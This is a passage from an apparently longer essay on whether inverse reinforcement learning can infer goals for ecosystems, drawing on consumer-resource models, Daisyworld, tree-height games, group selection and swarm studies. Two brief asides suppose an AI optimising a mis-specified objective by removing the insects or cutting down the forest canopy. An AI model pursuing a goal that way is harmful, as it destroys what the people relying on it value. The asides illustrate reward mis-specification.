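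| Insects present | Vines | Shrubs | Beetles | Caterpillars | d | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.83 |
| Beetles only | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.08 |
| Caterpillars only | 1.99 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Both | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 1.88 |

With both insects present, the mixture of vines and shrubs has a *d* of 1.95, the lowest of any mixture that would stop both insects from increasing. A mixture of 1.5 units of vines and 0.6 of shrubs, for example, would also stop both, but its *d* would be 2.02.

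The population sizes are also the problem's *Lagrange multipliers*, which give the rate at which the minimum falls as each constraint is loosened. If the caterpillars needed 1.01 units of food instead of 1, they would stop increasing a little sooner and *d* would fall by about 0.011. The same change for the beetles would lower it by about 0.004. Dividing each fall by 0.01 gives roughly that species' population, and the match becomes exact as the change approaches zero. The needs of a species with a large population therefore account for a lot of the disturbance.

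### Which way the community is heading

When caterpillars join the beetles, *d* rises from 1.75 to 1.95. Marsland and colleagues prove that in a symmetric model with one stable state, every successful invasion by a new species raises *d*. Each new species adds a constraint, so fewer environments satisfy all the constraints, and the lowest *d* among them can't be lower than before.

Suppose a researcher tries to infer a goal from this. She arrives after an outbreak, when there are 0.8 units of beetles and 1.2 of caterpillars, the plants are nearly gone, and *d* is 3.17. As the insects starve, *d* falls to 1.95, and she concludes that the community's goal is to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. Her colleague studies a patch that no insects have reached yet. He sees *d* rise from 0 to 1.75 when beetles arrive and to 1.95 when caterpillars follow, and concludes that the community's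 goal is to disturb its surroundings as much as possible.

Q falls in both records, but that doesn't clearly make it a better candidate for a goal than *d*, because the two add up to 3.83 in every row of the table, apart from rounding. Across settled communities, minimising Q is therefore the same as maximising *d*. *Variable habitat conditions drive species covariation in the human microbiota* describes MacArthur's equilibrium as the point where consumers use the resources most effectively, which sounds very different from disturbing them least. Both descriptions fit the same beetles and caterpillars, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either as a statement of what the community is trying to do.

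It is also odd to call *d* the community's goal given where it comes from. When a shopper on a budget looks for the best meal she can afford, the goal is hers and the budget limits her. In MacArthur's model, *d* depends only on how the plants grow back, and the insects supply the limits. Each insect increases the disturbance by eating, and the disturbance stops growing only when food runs short. (An AI that minimised *d* without the constraint would simply remove the insects.)

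### When one species affects another more than it is affected

The proof needs symmetry. An extra unit of beetles must slow the growth of the caterpillars by as much as an extra unit of caterpillars slows the growth of the beetles. In the example, if the plants adjust quickly and *e* is also 1, the effect is

4.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 2.85 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.47

in both directions. Each term multiplies how much one insect eats of a plant by how much the other depends on it, so swapping the insects changes nothing. Marsland and colleagues also count interactions as symmetric if they become so when someone measures the populations differently, for instance by weight instead of by number.

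This covers a good range of models, including one in which the foods are plants that compete for space. If every kind of plant grows at the same rate and its food value is proportional to its size, *d* is proportional to the square of the share of land that is empty, so every mixture of plants that fills the ground counts as undisturbed. The objective function of a forest described by this model would have the same value for a stand of mahogany as for a thicket of weeds, as long as neither left gaps.

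The function also depends on the details of the model. It is no longer quadratic if the food comes from outside at a steady rate, as in many laboratory cultures. *Community-level cohesion without cooperation* (2015) studies a model much like MacArthur's, but in which species can gain or lose the ability to use each resource. Its species also consume resources in a slightly different way, so its objective function is different. A researcher looking for the Amazon's function would first have to know which of these models the Amazon resembled.

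A rainforest may well not resemble any of the communities that minimise a single function. Trees need light, water, nitrogen and phosphorus, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Ecologists often model this with Liebig's law of the minimum, under which the scarcest necessity limits growth. A tree limited by phosphorus still takes up water, so it can harm a neighbour limited by water, even though water doesn't limit the first tree's growth. The trees' effects on each other are then not symmetric. Symmetry also breaks down when one microbe feeds on another's waste and provides nothing useful in return.

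Marsland and colleagues handle these cases by treating the extra consumption or waste as a change in the supply, which moves the undisturbed state from which they measure *d*. The community still minimises the distance from this new point. But the size of the shift depends on the final populations, so nobody can calculate it exactly before finding the equilibrium. Their program finds the equilibrium by repeatedly guessing and correcting. The result can make good ecological sense, since microbial waste is an extra supply of food, but a function that depends on where the community ends up is much less like a goal that guided it there. The model based on Liebig's law also usually has several stable states, and which one a community reaches depends on where it starts.

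A rainforest's diversity is another difficulty. Cui, Marsland and Mehta explain in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) that in models like MacArthur's, the number of consumer species that can coexist stably is generally no greater than the number of resources. The Amazon has thousands of tree species and far fewer obvious resources. An ecologist could divide the resources more finely, for example by counting light at each height separately. She could also add chance and seed dispersal, which these models leave out, but then the theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

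The best test so far uses measurements from the 1980s, when K. Rothhaupt fed two species of rotifer, which are microscopic animals, on two kinds of algae in jars. Marsland and colleagues used these measurements to check the conditions for their principle. The interactions are symmetric if each animal's maximum rate of taking in carbon is the same on both foods. For *Brachionus calyciflorus*, the maximum growth rates on the two algae matched to within experimental error. *Brachionus rubens* grew less well when one alga was very dense, perhaps because the crowding interfered with its feeding, so the check used only the three lowest densities of that alga, where the model fitted well. The conditions can therefore hold, at least roughly, for two real species kept in the dark and supplied with food.

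### A competition that goes round in circles

Some communities have no function of this kind at all. Imagine three climbing plants, A, B and C, that cover all of the same ground between them. A overgrows B, B overgrows C, and C overgrows A, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors. If *a*, *b* and *c* are their shares of the ground, a simple model is

da/dt = a(b − c)

db/dt = b(c − a)

dc/dt = c(a − b)

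Suppose A covers 50% of the ground, B 30% and C 20%. A spreads because there is more B for it to overgrow than C to overgrow it, and B shrinks. With less B to overgrow it and plenty of A to overgrow, C spreads and A starts to lose ground. B then recovers because C is so common, and eventually all three shares return to exactly their starting values.

No quantity that depends only on the shares can keep rising or keep falling all the way round this loop, because it must return to its old value when the shares do. The product *abc* stays at 0.03 for ever, but no one would call that a goal, since a community that began with different shares would keep the product at a different value. If each plant gained slightly more by winning than it lost by being beaten, the shares would spiral in towards a third each, and *abc* would rise as they did. So closed loops rule out an objective function, but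 asymmetry doesn't always.

An IRL program could still return a reward for the three plants, since every deterministic system is optimal under some reward. The program might assign a reward to each change from one leading plant to the next, just as Reward B in the previous section rewarded each gap that closed. This reward would describe the loop, but it wouldn't identify a goal state for the community, because there isn't one.

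### Goal functions for whole ecosystems

Other ecologists have looked for a more general quantity that every developing ecosystem increases. They often call such quantities *goal functions* because of their role in explaining how ecosystems develop, but the name doesn't imply that an ecosystem has goals.

The oldest proposed function is power, the rate at which energy flows. *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2016) reports that Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that natural selection favours the organisms best at capturing available energy. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton extended the idea to ecosystems in 1955, arguing that systems develop towards the efficiency at which they produce the most power.

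That efficiency needn't be the highest possible. Suppose a plant converts a share *x* of its energy intake into growth, but can raise *x* only by taking in energy more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1 − *x*. Its growth is then proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is one half and zero when *x* is one, because a plant that wasted nothing would take in no energy.

*Self-organization and the Maximum Empower Principle in the Framework of max-plus Algebra* (2017) quotes Odum's own, broader statement of the principle, that the designs that prevail "maximize power intake, energy transformation, and those uses that reinforce production and efficiency". This statement lists several quantities but doesn't specify what happens when an ecosystem can increase one only by reducing another. *Throughflow centrality is a global indicator of the functional importance of species* (2012)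 describes a more definite measure, total system throughflow, which adds up the energy or matter passing through every part of the system.

Sven Jørgensen and Henning Mejer proposed in 1979 that ecosystems store as much *exergy* as they can. Exergy is the work something could do as it comes into balance with its surroundings. A fallen log contains exergy because it can burn, while the ash and warm air left afterwards contain very little.

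Robert Ulanowicz proposed *ascendency*, which combines the amount of flow with how orderly the flow is (*Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis*, 2011). It is the total flow multiplied by mutual information, which measures how much someone learns about where energy is going by finding out where it came from.

Maximising power and maximising ascendency can favour different food webs. Suppose 100 units of energy pass from two plants to two animals. If each animal eats a different plant, knowing the plant identifies the animal. This gives one bit of information, so the ascendency is 100. Now suppose that both animals eat both plants equally and 150 units flow. Knowing the plant no longer helps to predict the animal, so the ascendency is zero. If food webs develop towards maximum power, the second web should replace the first, and if they develop towards maximum ascendency, the reverse should happen.

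It is less clear whether the others conflict. Fath (2015) lists six goal functions, including maximum dissipation, in which an ecosystem gives off as much energy as it can, and minimum *specific* dissipation, in which it gives off as little as it can per unit of biomass. A forest can satisfy both at once. If its biomass grows from 10 to 100 while the energy it gives off each year grows from 5 to 20, its total dissipation rises while its dissipation per unit of biomass falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Mondal, Das and colleagues list both maximum and minimum entropy production, which some researchers think apply in different conditions, according to Chapman and colleagues. *Complementarity of ecological goal functions* (2001) uses network analysis to bring ten of these principles into one framework.

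This defence works best while a forest is growing back, when biomass, energy flow and recycling can all increase together. But because they can increase together, regrowth is poor evidence that forests maximise any one of them. Similarly, children get heavier and taller as they get better at talking, but this doesn't show that childhood maximises weight. A useful test would need a forest that could increase one quantity only by reducing another.

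Such tests are rare. Chapman and colleagues started with 520 papers that cited either Lotka or Odum and Pinkerton, and 246 on maximum entropy production, but kept only 32 that strongly emphasised ecology. They are optimistic about both principles and found growing interest in them, but report that neither has a widely accepted derivation.

A defender can also explain away almost any failure. *Throughflow centrality is a global indicator of the functional importance of species* says that the evolutionary limits of individual organisms restrain the maximisation of power. That is surely true, but if researchers can add limits after seeing the result, they can always conclude that the forest did the most it could. MacArthur's model avoids this problem because it includes the food each species needs from the start. An ecologist can measure those needs separately and find that the model's prediction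 is wrong.

### A planet with a temperature but no thermostat

A community can seem to have a goal if it minimises an objective function or keeps returning to the same condition after a disturbance. Some biologists objected to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis because they thought organisms would need foresight or planning to regulate the Earth. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, to show that they would not, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues explain in *Daisyworld* (2008).

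In the version that Watson and Lovelock published in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983), only black and white daisies live on the planet. White ground reflects 75 per cent of sunlight, bare ground 50 per cent and black ground 25 per cent, so black daisies are warmer than white ones. Both follow the same growth curve, in which T is the temperature where they stand:

growth = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

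Daisies grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. They spread into bare ground at this growth rate and die at a rate of 0.3.

For either colour to hold steady, its growth rate multiplied by the share of bare ground must equal 0.3. Both colours share the same bare ground, so their growth rates must be equal. The black daisies are warmer, and two different temperatures give the same growth rate only if they are equally far above and below 22.5 °C. With Watson and Lovelock's figure for how heat spreads across the planet, the black daisies are 10 °C warmer than the white, so the black must settle at 27.5 °C and the white at 17.5 °C.

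If a change in the sun warms Daisyworld, white daisies spread at the expense of black ones until the local temperatures of both return to their earlier values. Watson and Lovelock point out that this happens although the system contains no reference temperature. A household thermostat stores its setting, whereas Daisyworld's two temperatures, 27.5 °C for black daisies and 17.5 °C for white, follow from the equations. If the peak of the growth curve moved from 22.5 to 25 °C, both would rise by 2.5 degrees.

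On the same numbers, black and white daisies can coexist while the sun's brightness rises from about 0.74 to 1.36 on Watson and Lovelock's scale. A bare planet would warm from 5 °C to 51 °C over that range, but Daisyworld's average temperature falls from about 26 °C to 19 °C because white daisies gradually replace black ones. If Daisyworld were modelled as a thermostat, this cooling would count as overcorrection.

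Inverse reinforcement learning would have trouble here too. The closest thing to a preference in the model is the growth curve, which peaks at 22.5 °C for both black and white daisies, but neither colour settles at that temperature. A researcher who saw the black daisies return to 27.5 °C after every disturbance could reasonably, but wrongly, infer that they preferred 27.5 °C.

Watson and Lovelock called it "rather tenuous" to extend the model to the Earth. Feedback from living things can also make conditions less stable, and a critique of Gaia whose abstract appears on SciSpace argues that many of the biological processes that affect the climate do this. The Amazon's recycling of rain could destabilise the forest in this way. If drought kills enough trees, the remaining trees release less water vapour, less rain falls further west, and more trees die. Whether a forest restores itself or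 collapses depends on the strength of particular feedbacks, which researchers have to measure.

### Having a function and pursuing it

A soap film stretched across a wire loop settles into a shape that minimises its area. Each part of the film pulls on the parts next to it, and the pulls balance only when no slightly different shape would have a smaller area. Physicists find it useful to calculate the area, but they don't think the film is trying to reduce it.

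Marsland and colleagues' function is useful for prediction. Given two snapshots of a community with the same food supply, an ecologist can work out which came later by measuring the food and calculating *d*, without knowing anything about the consumers. Someone who follows Dennett could ask why that isn't enough to treat the community as an agent. It isn't enough because the ecologist makes the prediction without attributing any beliefs or desires to the community, so she doesn't need the intentional stance.

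The two kinds of description also lead to different expectations when something changes. A monkey that wants figs will look for another route if a branch breaks. Watson and Lovelock tried a similar change on Daisyworld by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out. The planet still had a stable temperature, but by Watson and Lovelock's explanation it was below 22.5 °C, where further cooling slows the black daisies' growth. The same growth curve now produced a different stable temperature, and nothing brought the planet back to 27.5 °C.

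The insects' community likewise seems to pursue neither a low *d* nor a high one. If it were pursuing a low *d*, the beetles might be expected to keep the caterpillars out, since their arrival raises *d* from 1.75 to 1.95, but they don't. Nor do the insects push *d* past 1.95 when they could, as might be expected if the community were pursuing a high *d*. The beetles do eat less in total after the caterpillars arrive, but only because three-quarters of the beetles have starved.

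## When competing organisms behave as one agent

The trees in a forest compete for light, and a record of the whole forest shows only the outcome of that competition. A researcher who infers a goal from the record treats that outcome as the forest's choice, even though competition can easily leave every competitor worse off than it might have been.

### Why trees are tall

Suppose two neighbouring trees share light worth 10 units of sugar, and each can be short or tall. A short trunk costs 1 unit and a tall one costs 4. Trees of equal height get 5 units of light each, but a tall tree next to a short one gets 9 and leaves it only 1. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The table shows what the trees have left after paying for their trunks, with the first tree's amount first:

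| | Second tree short | Second tree tall |
|---|---|---|
| First tree short | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| First tree tall | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A tree is 1 unit better off tall, whatever the height of its neighbour. Both therefore end up tall with 1 unit each, although they would have had 4 each if both had stayed short. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither tree could do better by changing its height alone. The trees can reach it without reasoning, because a tree with more sugar can make more seeds, so genes for height spread.

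*Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) explains the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as the result of an arms race. How much a plant gains from height depends on the heights of the other plants, and the resulting competition produces vegetation that is inefficient for growth. Ecologists can test the predictions of such models, for example that vegetation is taller where there is more leaf area per square metre of ground. In 1982 Thomas Givnish used one to predict that plants should settle at a greater height where plant cover is denser, and data on forest herbs supported this prediction well.

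In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagines a "Forest of Friendship" whose trees have somehow agreed to stay 10 feet high. Its canopy catches as much light as one at 100 feet, and the trees don't use energy growing long trunks. Then a mutant grows to 11 feet. The extra light gives it more energy than the extra foot requires, so its descendants spread until every tree is 11 feet tall. By then, all the trees are using energy on the extra foot and getting no extra light. A 12-foot mutant can now spread in the same way. The trees stop getting taller only when another foot would require more energy than the added light would provide.

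### A forest that seems to value wood

Suppose an observer treats the two trees as a single agent with four options and sees it "choose" two tall trunks. If she assumes that it takes its best option, she needs a reward that ranks two tall trunks highest. A reward of 1 for each tall trunk meets this requirement, and she concludes that the forest values wood.

Her reward has some predictive value, because whenever a tree gains by changing its height, the number of tall trunks goes up by one. That number is therefore an objective function for the pair in the sense of the previous section. But it is a very poor guide to what is good for the trees, which together have 8 units of sugar left when both are short, 5 when one is tall and 2 when both are. Any score that goes up when both trees do better must rank two short trees above two tall ones, so no such score can fit what she saw. If she had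 assumed that the forest maximises the trees' combined sugar, then under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 she would have expected two tall trees about twice in 1,000 choices, and she would have dropped the idea at once.

She could discover her mistake by removing one tree. The other would then get all 10 units of light at any height, so it would have 9 left if it were short and 6 if it were tall. A forest that valued wood would still favour the tall trunk. The test is slower with real trees, because a tree in a field still has the genes of ancestors that grew in crowds. Even so, Dawkins points out that trees in the open often have leafy branches down to the ground, while those in a dense forest have bare trunks and most of their leaves at the top.

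Fitting a separate reward to each tree, assuming that each responds to its neighbour, would work better here. The observer could then find that each tree's reward rises with the light it gets and falls with the size of its trunk. But she would still have to decide how to combine the rewards. An AI that maximised their sum would cut the forest down to 10 feet, destroying the high canopy that monkeys live in.

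### Selection between groups and within them

A grove of short trees has more sugar for seeds than a grove of tall ones, so natural selection could in principle favour groves that stay short. Biologists use an equation by George Price to separate this effect from the competition inside each grove:

expected change in p = cov(w_i, p_i) over groups + average over groups of cov(w_ij, p_ij)

Here p_ij indicates whether tree *j* in group *i* carries a certain gene, and w_ij is the tree's expected number of offspring relative to the population average. p_i and w_i are the averages for group *i*. A covariance is positive when carriers of the gene, or groups with more carriers, tend to leave more offspring.

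Suppose half of all trees carry a gene for staying short, they grow in pairs, and each leaves offspring in proportion to the sugar it has left. The outcome then depends on which trees end up side by side:

| How the pairs form | Effect between pairs | Effect within pairs | Short trees in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (half the pairs are mixed) | +0.15 | −0.25 | 40% |
| Partly clumped (a third are mixed) | +0.20 | −0.17 | 53% |
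| Only with their own kind | +0.30 | 0 | 80% |

In the partly clumped population, short trees spread because pairs of them do so well. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, accept that selection between groups is at work in such cases, but they don't think this is enough to treat the group as an adapted unit, as some biologists would. The tall tree in every mixed pair still profits at its neighbour's expense, so selection isn't shaping the pair to do as well as it can.

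To decide when a group may be treated as an agent that maximises its own reproductive success, a biologist can look for six links between the mathematics of selection and the mathematics of maximising. For example, if every group is doing as well as possible, no gene's share should be expected to change. If all the groups fall equally short of the best, some new variant should be able to spread. If no variant could spread and no gene's share is changing, every group should be doing as well as possible.

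All six links hold when the members of each group are clones, because selection then has no genetic differences within a group to act on. Four hold when the members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring, a condition biologists call full repression of competition. When members differ genetically and can compete, none of the six is guaranteed.

Two links fail when competition is repressed, because a group may get stuck. Members can do better only if their whole group does better, but an improvement might require two different variants in the same group, and a new variant will rarely end up in a group with the other. Groups of clones avoid this problem because every member carries the new variant as soon as one does.

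Even if a group passed this test, a researcher would learn less about its values than she might hope. Gardner and Grafen give the group the goal of reproducing because earlier writers on superorganisms did so. They call the choice largely arbitrary, since treating a group as an agent doesn't commit anyone to a particular goal. They also distinguish adaptation from luck. A closed canopy that happened to help a whole forest would be an adaptation of the forest only if selection had favoured it for that reason.

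Price's equation can register selection between groups even when being in a group has no effect on the members' success. If some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, those groups will do better even if their members never interact. An alternative called contextual analysis counts a group effect only if the group's make-up affects its members' success over and above their own traits. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* (Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte) distinguishes two ways of understanding the links between selection and optimisation, which have different implications for group adaptation.

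### Bodies, colonies and forests

Okasha, a philosopher of biology, later proposed a condition that doesn't depend on one equation. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that treating an organism as an agent requires *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal and don't work against one another. An animal's eyes, legs and stomach all help it survive and reproduce. If its eyes had evolved to find food but its legs had evolved to carry it away from that food, we couldn't identify a goal for the whole animal.

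An animal's body comes close to meeting both standards. All its cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they are clones apart from new mutations. The exceptions are cancerous cells and genes that get into more than their share of eggs or sperm.

In honeybee colonies, workers destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay. This policing represses competition so thoroughly that biologists can explain most of a colony's visible traits as serving the colony. Gardner and Grafen say that sterile workers, which are common in ants, don't guarantee a unified colony. In many ant species, a worker is more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Selection on workers therefore favours a larger share of females than selection on queens does, and the colony's sex ratio can reflect this conflict between workers and queen.

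Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, point out that earlier versions of the formal theory of group adaptation assumed groups without distinct classes, although biologists first used the word "superorganism" for insect colonies with queens and workers. Their version can treat such a colony as an agent that maximises its fitness, under various assumptions about which members control its traits and how closely they are related.

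A rainforest is at the far end of the scale. Its organisms belong to thousands of species with separate gene pools, and nothing gives them equal chances of leaving offspring. Dawkins writes that cheetahs look superbly designed to kill gazelles, and gazelles to escape cheetahs, and asks whose side their designer could be on. The same question arises about a rainforest's jaguars and peccaries if someone asks what the forest as a whole is trying to do with them. Clements called plant communities organisms and compared their development to growth, but that comparison doesn't remove the conflict.

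A researcher has a much stronger case for inferring a goal for part of the forest, such as a single peccary or an ant colony, than for the Amazon as a whole. She would probably infer different goals for neighbouring peccaries or colonies.

### Breeding whole ecosystems

Different species can become one organism, however. The parts of our cells that release energy from food descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and so do the parts of plant cells that capture light. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober argued in the late 1980s that selection could also unite looser communities. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* recounts their example of insects, such as beetles, that carry mites, nematode worms and microbes from one short-lived patch of food to the next. Each trip works a little like reproduction for the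 community being carried. The communities differ slightly from beetle to beetle, and those that help their beetle may spread further.

Wilson later tested the idea with William Swenson and Roberta Elias by breeding whole ecosystems as a farmer breeds cattle (*Artificial ecosystem selection*, 2000). In one experiment they grew plants in pots of soil, chose pots by the weight of their plants, and used soil from those pots to start the next set. They also selected communities living in pond water. According to Science News' *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*, each small container held thousands of species and millions of individuals. The researchers found that the ecosystems differed and passed on part of the difference to their "offspring".

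Later results have been uneven. In *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023) compared 13 experiments whose controls used randomly chosen parent communities. On average, deliberate selection shifted the chosen trait about 28 per cent further than random choice did, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −7 to +76 per cent. Most of the experiments moved the trait in the intended direction, though sometimes only slightly. In one of Swenson's own experiments, on microbes that break down a pollutant, the experimenters kept the best three of the 15 communities in each line, and the selected lines ended up only 0.2 per cent better than the controls.

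The most successful experiment improved a community's ability to break down a fungicide about ninefold compared with choosing communities at random. It used 92 communities in a selection line and never mixed them. Yu and colleagues found that having more communities and not mixing them were both associated with better results across the experiments, though 13 experiments are few for such comparisons. This fits the table of tree pairs, where the effect between groups was strongest when the groups differed most.

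These experiments show that selection can shape a community, which is evidence that the idea is not absurd. But the experimenters supplied the goal, dozens of communities and a way for the best to reproduce, none of which the Amazon has had. Simulations of the same procedure raise another doubt, because a single dominant species often does what the experimenter is selecting for when the task is easy for it, and the other species may contribute little.

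### What a community can remember

A community may organise itself without any selection between communities. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, simulated 400 competing species that could evolve to compete less with one another. A mutation that lets species *i* avoid competition from species *j* helps more if *j* is common, and such mutations turn up more often if *i* is common. The speed of this change is therefore proportional to both population densities:

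v_ij = (m_i g μ / k_i) x_i x_j

where x is a species' density, m_i is its growth rate, k_i is the density it would reach without competitors, μ is how often helpful mutations occur and g is how much each one helps. If two species have densities of 10 and a third has a density of 1, competition between the first two weakens ten times as fast as competition between either of them and the third. The model also keeps the total competition each species faces constant, so avoiding one competitor means meeting more of the others.

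Species that are often common at the same time thus become better at living together. Artificial neural networks can learn by the same rule, which strengthens the connection between two units whenever both are active. Power and colleagues therefore expected their community to form memories as these networks do, and it did. After 800 rounds of evolution in one climate, the community returned to the mixture of species suited to that climate even when they changed the climate. When they alternated between two climates as it evolved, it acquired two stable mixtures. It could rebuild either one from a fragment or from a largely scrambled starting mixture.

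An ecologist watching this community recover from a disturbance could reasonably think it was pursuing a target, and an IRL program would return a reward for the old mixture. But Power and colleagues stress that this kind of learning, unlike learning from a reward, reinforces what happened often rather than what turned out well. The community's "target" is only a record of what used to be common, and restoring it in a new climate could be bad for most of the species. The learning also makes the community respond less to changes in its surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of the adaptation that Kenton's test is meant to detect.

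The simulation is far simpler than a forest. It includes only competition, with no predators or pollinators, and it assumes symmetric interactions, as the proof about MacArthur's community did. Still, it shows that a community can look purposeful even if selection has never acted on the community as a whole.

### Experiments at every scale

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, would not judge a system's agency from its evolutionary history alone. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) he argues that researchers have to find out by experiment how much agency a system has, whether it is a cell, an organ or a swarm. He suggests trying different ways of changing what it does. An experimenter can alter a clock's behaviour only by changing its parts, but she can reset a thermostat's target, train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons.

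One of his main examples is regeneration in flatworms. His laboratory briefly disturbed the electrical signals between cells in pieces of worm, and some of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again, with no further treatment, the new pieces also grew two heads, although their genes had not changed. The tissue seems to store a target shape, which the experiment had changed.

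A forest could fail Gardner and Grafen's test and still do well on Levin's, since he tests what a system can do now. The simulated community of 400 species would meet Levin's test to some degree, because a long spell in a new climate changes the mixture of species it returns to. Ecologists could try something similar in the Amazon by planting an unusual mix of species over a large area and seeing whether that mix came back after storms. If it did, they would have to rule out the simpler explanation that it came back because its seeds were the ones lying nearby. Nobody knows how to train a forest with rewards, or what would count as a reward for it. This is weak evidence against agency, because researchers may not have found the right method yet.

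### Fungi between the trees

The forest might be more unified than the tree-height game suggests if its trees shared what they captured. A single fungus can connect the roots of several trees. In 1997 the forest ecologist Suzanne Simard and colleagues reported an experiment on young paper birches and Douglas firs in British Columbia. They gave the two species carbon dioxide labelled with different forms of carbon, to trace carbon moving in both directions. The firs received more carbon from the birches than they gave back, and their net gain averaged 6 per cent of the labelled carbon taken up in photosynthesis. Shading the firs affected the size of this gain. Nearby cedars, which don't share those fungi, also picked up a little carbon, so some of the carbon had probably travelled through the soil.

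Simard later wrote about old "mother trees" that support the young ones around them, especially their own offspring, and the idea became popular with the public. In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones (one of Simard's co-authors in 1997) and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field evidence. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that fungal networks are widespread in forests, or that they generally help seedlings grow. Experiments had most often found no clear effect on seedlings, and had found harm about as often as benefit. The reviewers found no published field evidence that trees use the networks to favour their offspring. They also showed that scientists had increasingly overstated the results of earlier studies when citing them.

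Two other groups published critical reviews at about the same time. Defenders of the network research have since replied that the 2023 review opened with media accounts of Simard's memoir, and that a fundamental shift in knowledge always meets resistance. Both points may be true, but neither shows whether connected seedlings grow better. To find out, researchers need field experiments that separate carbon moving through fungi from carbon moving through soil, and that measure growth. They would have to repeat these experiments in the tropics, since most Amazonian trees live with a different group of fungi from the ones in Simard's birches and firs.

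Even a proven flow of carbon need not mean cooperation. In *Where the wood wide web narrative went wrong*, an article for general readers, Jones, Hoeksema and Karst (2023) mention herbs on the forest floor that don't make their own sugars and take them from trees through the fungi.

In the two-tree table, sharing would end the arms race if the network moved more than 1 unit of sugar from the taller tree to the shorter one whenever their heights differed. Each tree would then do better by staying short, whatever its neighbour did. Six per cent of all the light in the game is 0.6 units, which isn't enough. With a larger transfer, a tree that grew tall and kept its sugar would do best of all, so genes for withholding sugar would spread unless something prevented it. A fungus that drew sugar from every tree it touched might prevent this, much as policing does in a beehive, but selection would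 favour fungi that kept the sugar for their own growth.

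## What the method has returned on non-human systems

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program would return some reward for a forest's trees whether they share sugar or compete for light. Researchers can more easily judge how far to trust such a reward by testing IRL on systems whose goals they know something about independently. Hardly anyone believes that atoms have goals, for example, and a mouse that an experimenter has made thirsty wants water. An experimenter can also train a language model on a reward she chose and check whether IRL recovers it.

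### Atoms and flocks

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring a reward for each member of a swarm from the behaviour of the whole swarm. The method applies when all the members are alike and each observes only its own surroundings. Interchangeable members share one value function, so a researcher can use IRL methods designed for a single agent.

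The program starts with a guessed reward and computes how swarm members pursuing it would behave. It compares this behaviour with the recorded swarm, adjusts the reward to favour situations that are more common in the recording, and repeats.

One of the swarms was the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. It was a grid of 100 by 100 atoms, each with a "spin" that points up or down. Each atom observed how many of the 24 atoms nearest to it pointed the other way, and could either keep its spin or flip it. Šošić and colleagues generated the recorded behaviour with a rule that made every atom adopt the spin of most of its neighbours, rather than taking it from a real magnet.

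The program returned a reward for an atom that matched its neighbours. It returned a neutral reward, rather than a penalty, for an atom that differed from nearly all of them. That makes some sense, because those neighbours mostly match one another and the atom can match them with a single flip.

The other swarm was the Vicsek model, in which 200 particles move across a square at constant speed. At each step, a particle turns to the average direction of the particles near it, with a random error, typically about 10 degrees. For the IRL program, each particle observed the angle between its own direction and that average, sorted into 36 bins, and chose one of 13 turns between 60 degrees left and 60 degrees right. The program inferred a reward that was high for particles aligned with their neighbours and low for the rest. New particles that learned from this reward flocked much as the originals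 had, and did clearly better than particles with a handwritten reward given only for near-perfect alignment.

Šošić and colleagues write that IRL typically has no ground truth to compare a reward with, and they call this an inherent problem. They judged their own reward by whether it looked plausible and reproduced the behaviour, and they say that the Vicsek model has no "true" reward. The particles follow an averaging rule and the atoms a majority rule. Neither system has a goal, but the program had no way to report that, so it returned a sensible-looking reward for both.

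The reward also belongs to each atom, not to the magnet. Suppose the left half of the magnet points up and the right half points down. An atom next to the dividing line points the same way as 14 of its neighbours and the opposite way to 10, so it keeps its spin. Atoms further from the line match even more of their neighbours. The magnet therefore stays divided for ever, although flipping one whole half would align the atoms along the line with all their neighbours. Anyone who took the atoms' reward for the magnet's goal would wrongly expect it to end up pointing one way. The atoms are stuck in the same way as the two tall trees in the previous section.

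This method might work on a plantation of identical trees of the same age. The Amazon's thousands of species are not interchangeable, and even if they were, the method would infer a reward for a tree, not for the forest.

### Worms looking for a temperature

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up. It later seeks out that temperature if it had food there and avoids it if it starved there. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied IRL to the worms in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. Biologists had long known about the worms' temperature preferences, so the team could check its result against them.

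The researchers raised worms at 20 °C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Each plate covered one of three temperature ranges, the lowest being 14–20 °C and the highest 20–26 °C. They described a worm's state by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing, and left out its position because a worm can't tell where it is on the plate.

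A moving worm tends to keep going the way it is already going, so the model separates drifting from steering:

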